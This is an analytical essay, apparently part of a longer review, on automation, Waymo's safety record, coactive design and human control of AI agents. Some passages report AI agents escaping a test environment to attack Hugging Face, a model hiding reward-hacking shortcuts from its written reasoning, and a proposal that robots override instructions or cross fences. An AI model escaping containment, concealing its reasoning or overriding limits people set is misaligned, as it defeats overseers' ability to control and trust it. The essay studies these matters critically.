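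There is also a gap between steps 2 and 4. The table is about adding automation to systems that people still help to run, and most of its complications arise only when a person is involved. For example, a pilot can't lose track of the autopilot's mode if the plane has no pilot. The problems could therefore be worst when a machine does most of a job and a person does the rest, and then lessen once the machine does all of it. Norman made a similar point about the autopilots of the 1980s, which he thought would improve with either less intelligence or more. A designer who accepts the table might decide to finish automating the job, as Waymo did when it gave up on a car that needed a driver ready to take over.

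### The exceptions

Bradshaw and colleagues accept that "unsupervised activity is desirable or necessary" at times, for example in distant spacecraft and some industrial manufacturing jobs. Another example comes from their later work on a robotics competition, where a walking robot had to keep its own balance because of a 500-millisecond delay between it and its operator.

A short calculation shows why the operator couldn't help. A stiff robot standing still falls like an upside-down pendulum, and a small lean grows as follows:

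Lean after t seconds = initial lean × cosh(t / √(h/g))

Here h is the height of the robot's center of mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh is a function that starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. If h is one meter, a lean of 2 degrees grows to 5 degrees in half a second. If the operator takes another quarter of a second to react, the lean passes 10 degrees before any correction arrives. Training the operator would hardly help, since most of the delay comes from the connection.

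People help least where they are too slow, out of contact, or less reliable than the machine. The robot's operator is too slow, and a distant probe's controllers are out of contact when something goes wrong. Bradshaw and colleagues don't explain the factory jobs, but presumably a machine is more reliable than a person at making the same weld all day. The first two conditions change little from year to year. But few engineers in 2013 would have put city driving on the list of exceptions, and the list is likely to grow as machines become more reliable.

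### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period. According to Smart Cities Dive, the driverless cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68 percent lower, and its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81 percent lower.

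It was difficult to count the same kind of crash for automated cars and human drivers. Throughout those years, companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention. About half of human drivers' crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported. The IIHS researchers therefore read the companies' reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but left out one where somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they kept 22 percent, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

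Given chance variation in a sample of 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. The researchers' judgment about which crashes to discard is a bigger source of doubt, but the difference would disappear only if they had wrongly discarded about 139 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they kept. The results also varied by city. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

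The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two further limits. During the study, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. They also often drove empty, so fewer people were in them to get hurt.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million driverless miles, now including Atlanta. It shows 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). The reduction depends on the type of crash:

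| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Empty seats can't explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car. The smallest improvement in the table is in rear-end crashes, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of rear-ending other vehicles was 91 percent lower than human drivers', but its rate of being rear-ended was only 40 percent lower.

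Waymo's researchers built the human baseline from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. They adjusted the result to match the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that last correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

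The human baseline varies between cities much more than Waymo's record does. The cars had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, but the human baselines are 1.95 and 6.71. The size of Waymo's advantage in each city therefore depends heavily on how its researchers modeled human driving, and the company has an interest in the result. But the advantage would disappear only if they had overestimated the overall human rate more than fivefold. IIHS, which doesn't sell robotaxis, also found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes.

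Waymo has published an earlier version of its analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles, and Claims Journal (2026) reports its result as 79 percent fewer injury crashes.

All these studies compare Waymo with human drivers as a group, including drunk and sleepy ones. A sober taxi driver who knows the city would be harder to beat. The results also don't extend to other companies, because none disclosed enough mileage data for IIHS to calculate a crash rate.

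Even with these limits, ordinary driving on the streets Waymo serves is now one of the exceptions, since the cars are more reliable than the drivers they replace. Full autonomy is no longer "barely possible" if it means doing a bounded task without a human driver, though the cars still sometimes request advice from remote workers. According to IIHS, no car is fully autonomous in the broader sense of driving anywhere in any conditions. Having a person supervise from behind the wheel might not make the cars safer, since people are bad at monitoring automation.

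### The case against fully autonomous agents

A machine's safety record doesn't settle whether people should give up control of it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should always keep some control. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for people to share.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. Higher up, it chooses between paths a programmer has written, then which tools to use, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which the paper calls full autonomy, it writes and runs new code. Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints".

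Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, such as efficiency, privacy and truthfulness. They concluded that it could raise or lower efficiency, but would only increase the risks to safety, security and privacy. Their main reason is that people have to set an agent's limits in advance. A programmer who decides which functions an agent can use can stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that can write new functions may find a way to contact them that the programmer never considered. Individually harmless steps can also combine to cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, and prefer agents that leave people some control.

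"The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" ends with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a good argument for requiring a person's agreement before anything as irreversible as a nuclear launch, but it is much less relevant to an agent that writes code overnight for a programmer to test in the morning.

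Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with autonomy, but they give no rates of harm for agents at different levels. Robotaxis are a counterexample to the broad version of this claim, because passengers give up all control of the driving and fewer people get hurt than with human drivers. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that a robotaxi isn't fully autonomous in their sense, since it doesn't write its own software and the company can recall it.

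A bigger problem is that they define full autonomy in two ways. One definition covers any agent that writes and runs new code. That includes ordinary programming agents such as Claude Code, and it is hard to argue that these have no clear benefit. The other covers only agents that can go beyond the limits people have set. The case against building those is much stronger, but it doesn't apply to most of the agents that companies mean to sell.

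Mitchell and colleagues also respond to people who want full autonomy. Some of these people think it would help us understand human intelligence, or that strong AI could compensate for human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task, would help solve problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone develops such an AI, people should still keep some control over it. This is reasonable as long as keeping control has few drawbacks.

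Human control has greater drawbacks where people are too slow or too unreliable, and some writers defend full autonomy even for weapons. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), which sides with Mitchell and colleagues, cites a 2022 article by Erich Riesen on the moral case for developing and using autonomous weapons. Hawley, who criticized the Army's use of Patriot, accepted that defending against many missiles at once would require automation. But a crew can let a battery fire without approving each shot and still turn it off. Mitchell and colleagues want reliable override systems for agents too, and this part of their proposal would still apply even if machines became better than people at every task.

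### Who delegates authority and who answers for the result

"The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" assumes that "only people are held responsible for consequences", and that only people decide how much authority to delegate to machines. If so, even a flawless machine would need a person to authorize it and be responsible for what it does. The two claims need separate treatment, because the first is about whom people blame and the second is about what they permit.

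An incident in July 2026 cast doubt on the claim about delegation. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment the company had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

Nobody at OpenAI had given the agents permission to do this. Bradshaw and colleagues could reply that the agents never had authority, just as an unlocked door doesn't authorize a burglar to come in. But that defends the claim only by making it true by definition, so an engineer can no longer use it to predict how much a machine will actually do. The 2013 diagram has the same problem, because its axis for self-directedness doesn't separate the freedom people grant a machine from the freedom it has in practice.

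The claim about responsibility is now before a court. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

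Bonta's claims are still allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* already prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from avoiding blame by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. Similarly, since July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law may issue a notice to its manufacturer, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance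 Reporting Requirements* (2026).

These rules show that the premise about responsibility is partly a choice by lawmakers. The choice is sensible because a fine can persuade a company, but not a car, to be more careful. However, the party held responsible is often a company, and perhaps nobody in it made the decision that caused the harm. The victim may also have to bear the loss if a court finds that a company couldn't have anticipated what its agents did.

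Responsibility doesn't require supervision either. When a Waymo drives with nobody behind the wheel, the company can still receive a traffic notice. The premise is therefore a weak objection to a machine that does a bounded task alone. It is a stronger objection to a machine that nobody can stop, because whoever is responsible could pay for the damage but couldn't prevent more of it.

### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

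In November 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about the third reading of full autonomy, a machine over which people have no authority. The dispute concerned superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, it is logical for people to drive much less, and that refusing to hand over other decisions could become irrational or even unethical.

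Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

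The three executives stated their positions as follows:

- Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, writing software or designing a cancer drug.
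- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". He said that people need to stay in control even as the systems become more capable.
- Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

The three stated positions on who should govern are almost the same. Amodei emphasized this overlap and accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while they automated the same kinds of work. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published. Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

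His distinction is a good one, and it shows why self-driving cars are a poor argument for AI government. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, so researchers can compare drivers' safety by counting crashes. Governments often have to choose between goals that people disagree about, such as lower taxes and better hospitals, and counting crashes can't resolve those disagreements. A passenger who dislikes robotaxis can take another cab, and a regulator can withdraw the company's permit. Someone living under a government without appeal has no such options, however competent it is. Amodei made this point when he compared the question to the old argument over autocracy, whose supporters have also promised efficiency.

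The boundary is less clear in practice. An AI that allocates donor kidneys would be completing a life-critical task, but it would also be deciding whether age or time on the waiting list should count for more. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described, as only one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps using values derived from people. Distributing resources this way would be closer to governing than to driving a car.

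To judge whether a machine governs, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the people affected can challenge its decisions, and whether anyone has the power to reverse them, than to ask how much work it does. An AI might design a cancer drug entirely by itself, and a regulator could still refuse to approve it. Software that only decides who receives housing benefits does a much smaller job, but it governs without appeal if no official can overrule it. A formal right of appeal can also become worthless if the official hearing the appeal can't understand the decision and so has little basis for overturning it. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control".

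## Designing machines to work with people

People can control a machine only if they can tell what it is doing and can change what it does. Bradshaw and colleagues think engineers should make this possible as well as making machines more capable, but their essay gives no method. Two of them, Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, published a method with four other researchers the following year, after using it in a competition for disaster-response robots.

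### Strong silent automation

Woods's "strong silent automation", a capable machine that gives people too little information, can cause trouble even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a robot that carries medicines through a hospital stops in a corridor. It may be waiting for an elevator or it may be lost, and the nurses can't tell which. A nurse who pushes it aside may ruin a delivery that was going well, while one who leaves it alone may delay a patient's dose. With better navigation, the robot would get lost less often, but the nurses still wouldn't know why it had stopped.

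Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, ask designers to provide three properties:

- Observability means that others can see the relevant facts about a machine's condition and what it knows about the job. The hospital robot could display "waiting for elevator".
- Predictability means that others can anticipate a machine's actions well enough to plan their own. The robot could show which way it will turn when it leaves the elevator.
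- Directability means that others can influence what a machine does, through a command, a suggestion or a piece of information. A nurse could send the robot to a more urgent patient first.

Each property applies in both directions between people and machines. The robot will do better if it can detect a nurse hurrying toward it with a bed, and when a machine warns someone, it is mildly directing that person. Johnson and colleagues ask only for enough of each property to support the help that people and machines will give each other, and they caution that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They offer no measure of how much is enough, so designers have to find out by testing.

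### Coactive design, step by step

Coactive design starts from interdependence, the ways people and machines doing joint work rely on and can assist one another. Johnson and colleagues call interdependence hard when the help is necessary, as when a robot that can lift at most 50 pounds has to move a heavier box. They call it soft when the help is optional, such as telling a colleague that it has started to rain. They believe that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft interdependence, but this is an impression from their own work, and they give no measurements.

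Help also creates new needs. A blind person relies on a guide dog to get past obstacles, and the dog relies on the person to decide where to go. An engineer who adds a helpful feature therefore has to check what it will require from people.

The method goes as follows:

1. Break the job into subtasks, and list the knowledge, senses and skills that each one requires.
2. List the ways the team could divide the roles, naming who would perform each subtask and who might assist.
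3. Rate each performer as able to do the subtask, able but unreliable, able to do only part of it, or unable. Rate each assistant's help as impossible, necessary, useful for reliability, or useful for efficiency.
4. Choose which combinations to support, and work out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct.
5. Build something that meets those requirements, then check how it has changed the rest of the table.

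Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 research. The robot could avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudged which ones it could drive through, and a remote operator could help with this. The table below simplifies their analysis and replaces its colors with words.

| Subtask | Robot | Operator's help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an obstacle | Able | Not needed | The operator can see the obstacle (observability) |
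| Judge whether the robot can drive through it | Able but unreliable | Makes the answer more reliable | The robot always asks before going ahead if it is unsure (predictability) |
| Drive through or around it | Able | Not needed | The operator's answer changes the route (directability) |

All three requirements come from letting the operator help with the judgment. The operator can't judge an obstacle without seeing it, can't help without knowing when the robot needs an answer, and wastes effort if the robot ignores the answer. Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

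Under function allocation, an engineer would have given the judgment to either the robot or the operator, whichever was better at it. Coactive design lets either of them make it, so the robot can use the operator's answer when it's available and still move when the operator is busy.

The table lists the options but doesn't show which to choose, and Johnson and colleagues expect that choice to remain partly an art. They also don't directly address how to limit the time and effort that coordination takes. A hospital robot that asks nurses a sensible question every two minutes would meet the table's requirements, but the nurses could still find the interruptions maddening.

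### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created the competition to develop robots that could help after disasters. In the virtual first round, 26 teams operated the same simulated humanoid robot, called Atlas. It had to walk over mud, hills and debris, drive a car, attach a hose to a spigot and turn a valve. DARPA delayed communications by at least half a second. It also limited how much data teams could send, to encourage robots that worked alone.

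Johnson and Bradshaw's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), designed its system so that the robot and an operator could work closely together, and accepted the penalty for sending more data. It won with 52 of 60 points, while the runner-up scored 39. Each team's robot fell 12 times, so IHMC did not win by falling less often.

The team's interdependence table for picking up the hose led to different arrangements for different subtasks. Because of the delay, only the robot could keep its balance, so the engineers put a lot of work into reliable walking. A person could easily recognize the hose, so the engineers wrote no software for that. Instead, the operator placed a virtual hose on the screen to tell the robot where the real one was. Either the operator or the robot could position the robot's hand, but neither was fully reliable, so the team supported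 both. Only the operator could check that the robot had gripped the hose.

An early attempt to automate the grasp left out this last point. The engineers recorded the movements of a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay them. This kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip, and the operator couldn't check it while the script ran. They then played the script one step at a time with a preview of each movement, which made it observable and predictable. But if a step went wrong, the operator had to abandon the script and record it again. The version they kept let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

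In the competition's five hose runs, the operator used an average of ten scripts per run. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

Recovery matters because a run depends on many scripts. Suppose each of n scripts works with probability s, and the operator recovers from a failure with probability r. Then:

P(run succeeds) = (s + (1 − s)r)^n

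The expression in parentheses is the chance of getting past one script, either because it works or because the operator rescues it. In the hose runs, s was 42 out of 50, or 84 percent. With ten scripts and no recovery, a team would complete about 17 percent of its runs. If it recovered from half its failures, it would complete 43 percent, and if it recovered from nine in ten, 85 percent. To reach 85 percent with no recovery, each script would have to work more than 98 percent of the time. The formula assumes that failures are independent and that every script is essential, so the real figures would differ. Still, improving recovery may often be easier than making each script nearly perfect.

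Controls that the operator rarely used also mattered. The operator normally moved the robot's arm by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, which turned red if the robot couldn't reach that position. This method accounted for 99 percent of arm commands. For the other 1 percent, the operator set individual joints. Johnson and colleagues say the team would have failed three of the five runs without this option, which an engineer going by usage figures might have removed.

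*Seven Cardinal Virtues of Human-Machine Teamwork*, the 2014 sequel to the essay on myths, turned the team's experience into seven principles. Broadly, the principles are to judge a machine by what the whole team achieves, expect every part to fail sometimes, keep other ways of doing the job, and avoid spending money to automate what a person can easily do. This is good advice for a competition, but most of it is uncontroversial among engineers.

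The advice about spending depends on how often the machine will be used. The IHMC team had nine months to prepare and needed an operator for a few hours, so it made sense to have a person recognize the hose. A company with thousands of robots would pay for that person's time every day, but only once to develop software that does the same job. Waymo could hardly run its taxi service with an operator watching each car as closely as the IHMC team watched Atlas.

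#### The finals and operator error

The IHMC team came second in the trials that followed, where teams used real robots, and again in the 2015 finals. According to IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), its robot completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, which earned the team $1 million. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* reports that only three of the 23 teams finished all eight within the hour.

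*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts of what went wrong. All of the top six teams, including IHMC's, had a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. The robots moved too slowly to topple themselves, but the operators made mistakes while hurrying. Atkeson and colleagues had entered the contest believing that robots were the problem, but came to see the operators as "the real issue" and as the source of the robots' good performance as well as many of their failures.

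This is a concern for coactive design, because each extra way to direct a robot gives the operator another chance to make a mistake. Atkeson and colleagues want interfaces with few options, and suggest that the best one might have a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. But they also found that operators across the teams wanted to control their robots at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch quickly between them. The IHMC team's interface let its operators do this, and the team's hose runs depended on that ability.

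Their own robot combined the two approaches to some extent. Its software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and froze the robot if it was about to push itself over. The pause gave the operator enough time to take over and prevented several falls in practice and competition. Designers can therefore reduce the harm from operators' mistakes without taking away the operators' controls.

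Atkeson and colleagues also point out that nobody could pick up a fallen robot in a real nuclear disaster. By that standard, they think only two of the teams that attempted every task would have been useful on both days. IHMC was not one of them, because its robot fell on the stairs on the first day, partly due to an undetected software bug. One of the two teams was their own, so they were not neutral, but the IHMC team's recoveries in the virtual round would have been worth less if a fall had ended the mission.

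#### What the results say about the method

We can't tell from the competition how much coactive design contributed to these results. Johnson and colleagues judged their own method, and the same engineers didn't also compete using a different method. The virtual round is the best evidence, because every team had the same robot. Even there, the IHMC team may have won because it wrote better walking software. The team credits its analysis with showing that walking had to be reliable, but other teams could have reached that conclusion without such an analysis.

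The robots in the finals also differed. The winning team, KAIST, had a robot that combined legs and wheels, which worked well on flat floors, and the team had worked hard to keep its motors cool. According to The Robot Report, the third-placed team, from Carnegie Mellon University, shared control between people and robot much as the IHMC team did. The fourth-placed team relied on more direct control and used nine people to operate its robot. Close human involvement was thus normal among the leaders in 2015, in different forms.

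A better test would give trained operators the same robot with different interfaces. For example, half of the operators could preview and edit scripts, while the others could only start and stop scripts. If the first group completed no more runs, or made more mistakes under time pressure, that would count against the method.

### Applying the three properties to AI agents

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, so a person or another model can catch a bad plan in time. Even one such sentence from the autopilot would have helped the crew of the China Airlines 747.

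Written reasoning provides observability only if it reflects what the model does, and training can weaken that connection. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 13, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so the drop didn't mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

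The training that shapes a language model's behavior can also shape its account of that behavior. Engineers who build robots rarely face this problem. When the simulated Atlas's estimate of its position became inaccurate, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on the operator's screen, and the operator dragged it back. The error was visible because the display used the robot's estimate, and nobody had trained the robot to make that estimate look good. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to oversee.

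Designers can add a source of information that does not depend on what the model writes by having the harness record every command an agent runs and every file it changes. This record shows what the agent did but often not why, since an agent might delete a file to tidy up or to hide a mistake. Someone also has to read the record in time. Even a complete record would not have alerted OpenAI to its agents' attack on Hugging Face if nobody was reading it.

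A preview of an agent's changes before they take effect is the closest equivalent to the red virtual arm for making the agent predictable. NASA's engineers did better by running Claude's routes through a virtual copy of the Mars rover. Previews are less useful for an agent doing several hours of research, because its later steps depend on what it finds. A user could still ask for a short plan and a notice whenever the agent departs from it.

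The IHMC team's scripts illustrate what directability requires. A user who can only stop an agent is in the same position as the operator who had to abandon a script and record another. If the agent makes a mistake at step 12 of 30, the user should be able to correct that step and let the work continue. Experienced users of Claude Code, who approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more, already depend on being able to correct the agent partway through a task.

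The formula for scripts also applies to agents, which usually take many more steps. An agent that gets each of 100 essential steps right 99 percent of the time would finish 37 percent of its tasks. If a person or a checking program caught and repaired half of the errors, it would finish 61 percent. An error can be repaired only if the step can be undone, so approval beforehand matters more for an agent that sends emails or makes payments than for one that edits a draft.

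### Are machines teammates?

Coactive design treats people and machines as members of one team, which its critics think is the wrong model. Shneiderman cites the 2014 paper and denies that computers are "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He thinks designers who give up the idea will make better use of computers' distinctive features, such as advanced sensors and information-rich displays, and be clearer about who is responsible. He praises surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. Such a robot doesn't need intentions of its own, because its value comes from carrying out the surgeon's.

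Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass had objected on different grounds in 2007. They compared robots with what researchers knew about successful human teams and argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. People might therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. Groom and Nass suggested that designers look for other ways to organize groups of people and robots. Their opponents Klein, Woods and colleagues had already accepted part of this argument in 2004, when they wrote that no machine could yet enter fully into the agreement that teamwork requires.

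In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) make the general case for machines as teammates. They don't mention Groom and Nass, and they wrote before Shneiderman's paper appeared, so this is not a direct reply to either. They agree that machines are poor teammates, and rate dogs and two-year-old children as better ones than the most sophisticated technology of the time. But they think engineers should close this gap, and argue that closing it becomes more important as machines become more capable. The comparison with dogs partly answers Groom and Nass, since people can trust and work with a dog even though it doesn't think like a person.

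One of their examples is a planning program for NASA's Mars rovers. Engineers entered several hundred activities and constraints, pressed "Plan All", and got the best plan for the day. The plan looked so scrambled to them that they could hardly check or change it, and they nicknamed the program "the blender". They asked for a way to pin activities in place. The designers added one, but soon realized that the engineers mainly wanted the program to stop moving everything around, so they changed the algorithm to move people's choices as little as possible while still improving the plan. The engineers could then make plans much faster than expected, and NASA used the program for later missions. The example is a convincing case for designing the algorithm and the interface together, though Shneiderman could accept all of it and still call the result a better tool.

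Johnson and Vera also describe the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which its designers automated heavily so that it could sail with a small crew. It needed about 55 sailors, roughly a third of a frigate's crew, but each crew trained for 18 months instead of six. The total amount of training was therefore about the same, but the ship achieved only about a third as much as a frigate. The comparison is rough, because the frigate is slightly larger, and Johnson and Vera can only guess how much effort the designers put into teamwork.

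Their argument about cars has not held up well. In 2019 they thought Tesla had been wiser than Waymo to design for a driver, and noted that Tesla's cars had been on sale for years while Waymo's were not yet a commercial product. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers without a driver, and crash less often than human drivers. So a more capable machine can need less cooperation from its user, though it may instead need cooperation from other people, such as the remote workers who advise Waymo's cars and the police officers who deal with the cars at an accident.

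The dispute over the word "teammate" often makes little difference to the design. The IHMC team's virtual arm was a good display whether or not Atlas was the operator's partner. The word matters more when a machine has a reason to refuse an instruction, because people expect a tool to obey but may want a colleague to object.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should sometimes refuse instructions. Mirsky's model is the guide dog, which is trained not to step forward when a car is coming, even if its owner tells it to. A machine would need a standing goal, such as keeping its user safe, and would have to work out what the user wants and how the user plans to get it. If the plan conflicted with the machine's goal or the user's, the machine could propose another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the instruction.

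This kind of refusal is compatible with directability if the machine explains its refusal and leaves the person free to choose again. For more autonomous machines, Mirsky goes further, giving the example of a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to remove explosives from a fire. This might save lives if the robot is right about the fire, but if it is wrong, it would carry explosives out among people. The fence is there partly to guard against such mistakes. Designers can let a machine refuse to act without letting it cross limits that people have set.
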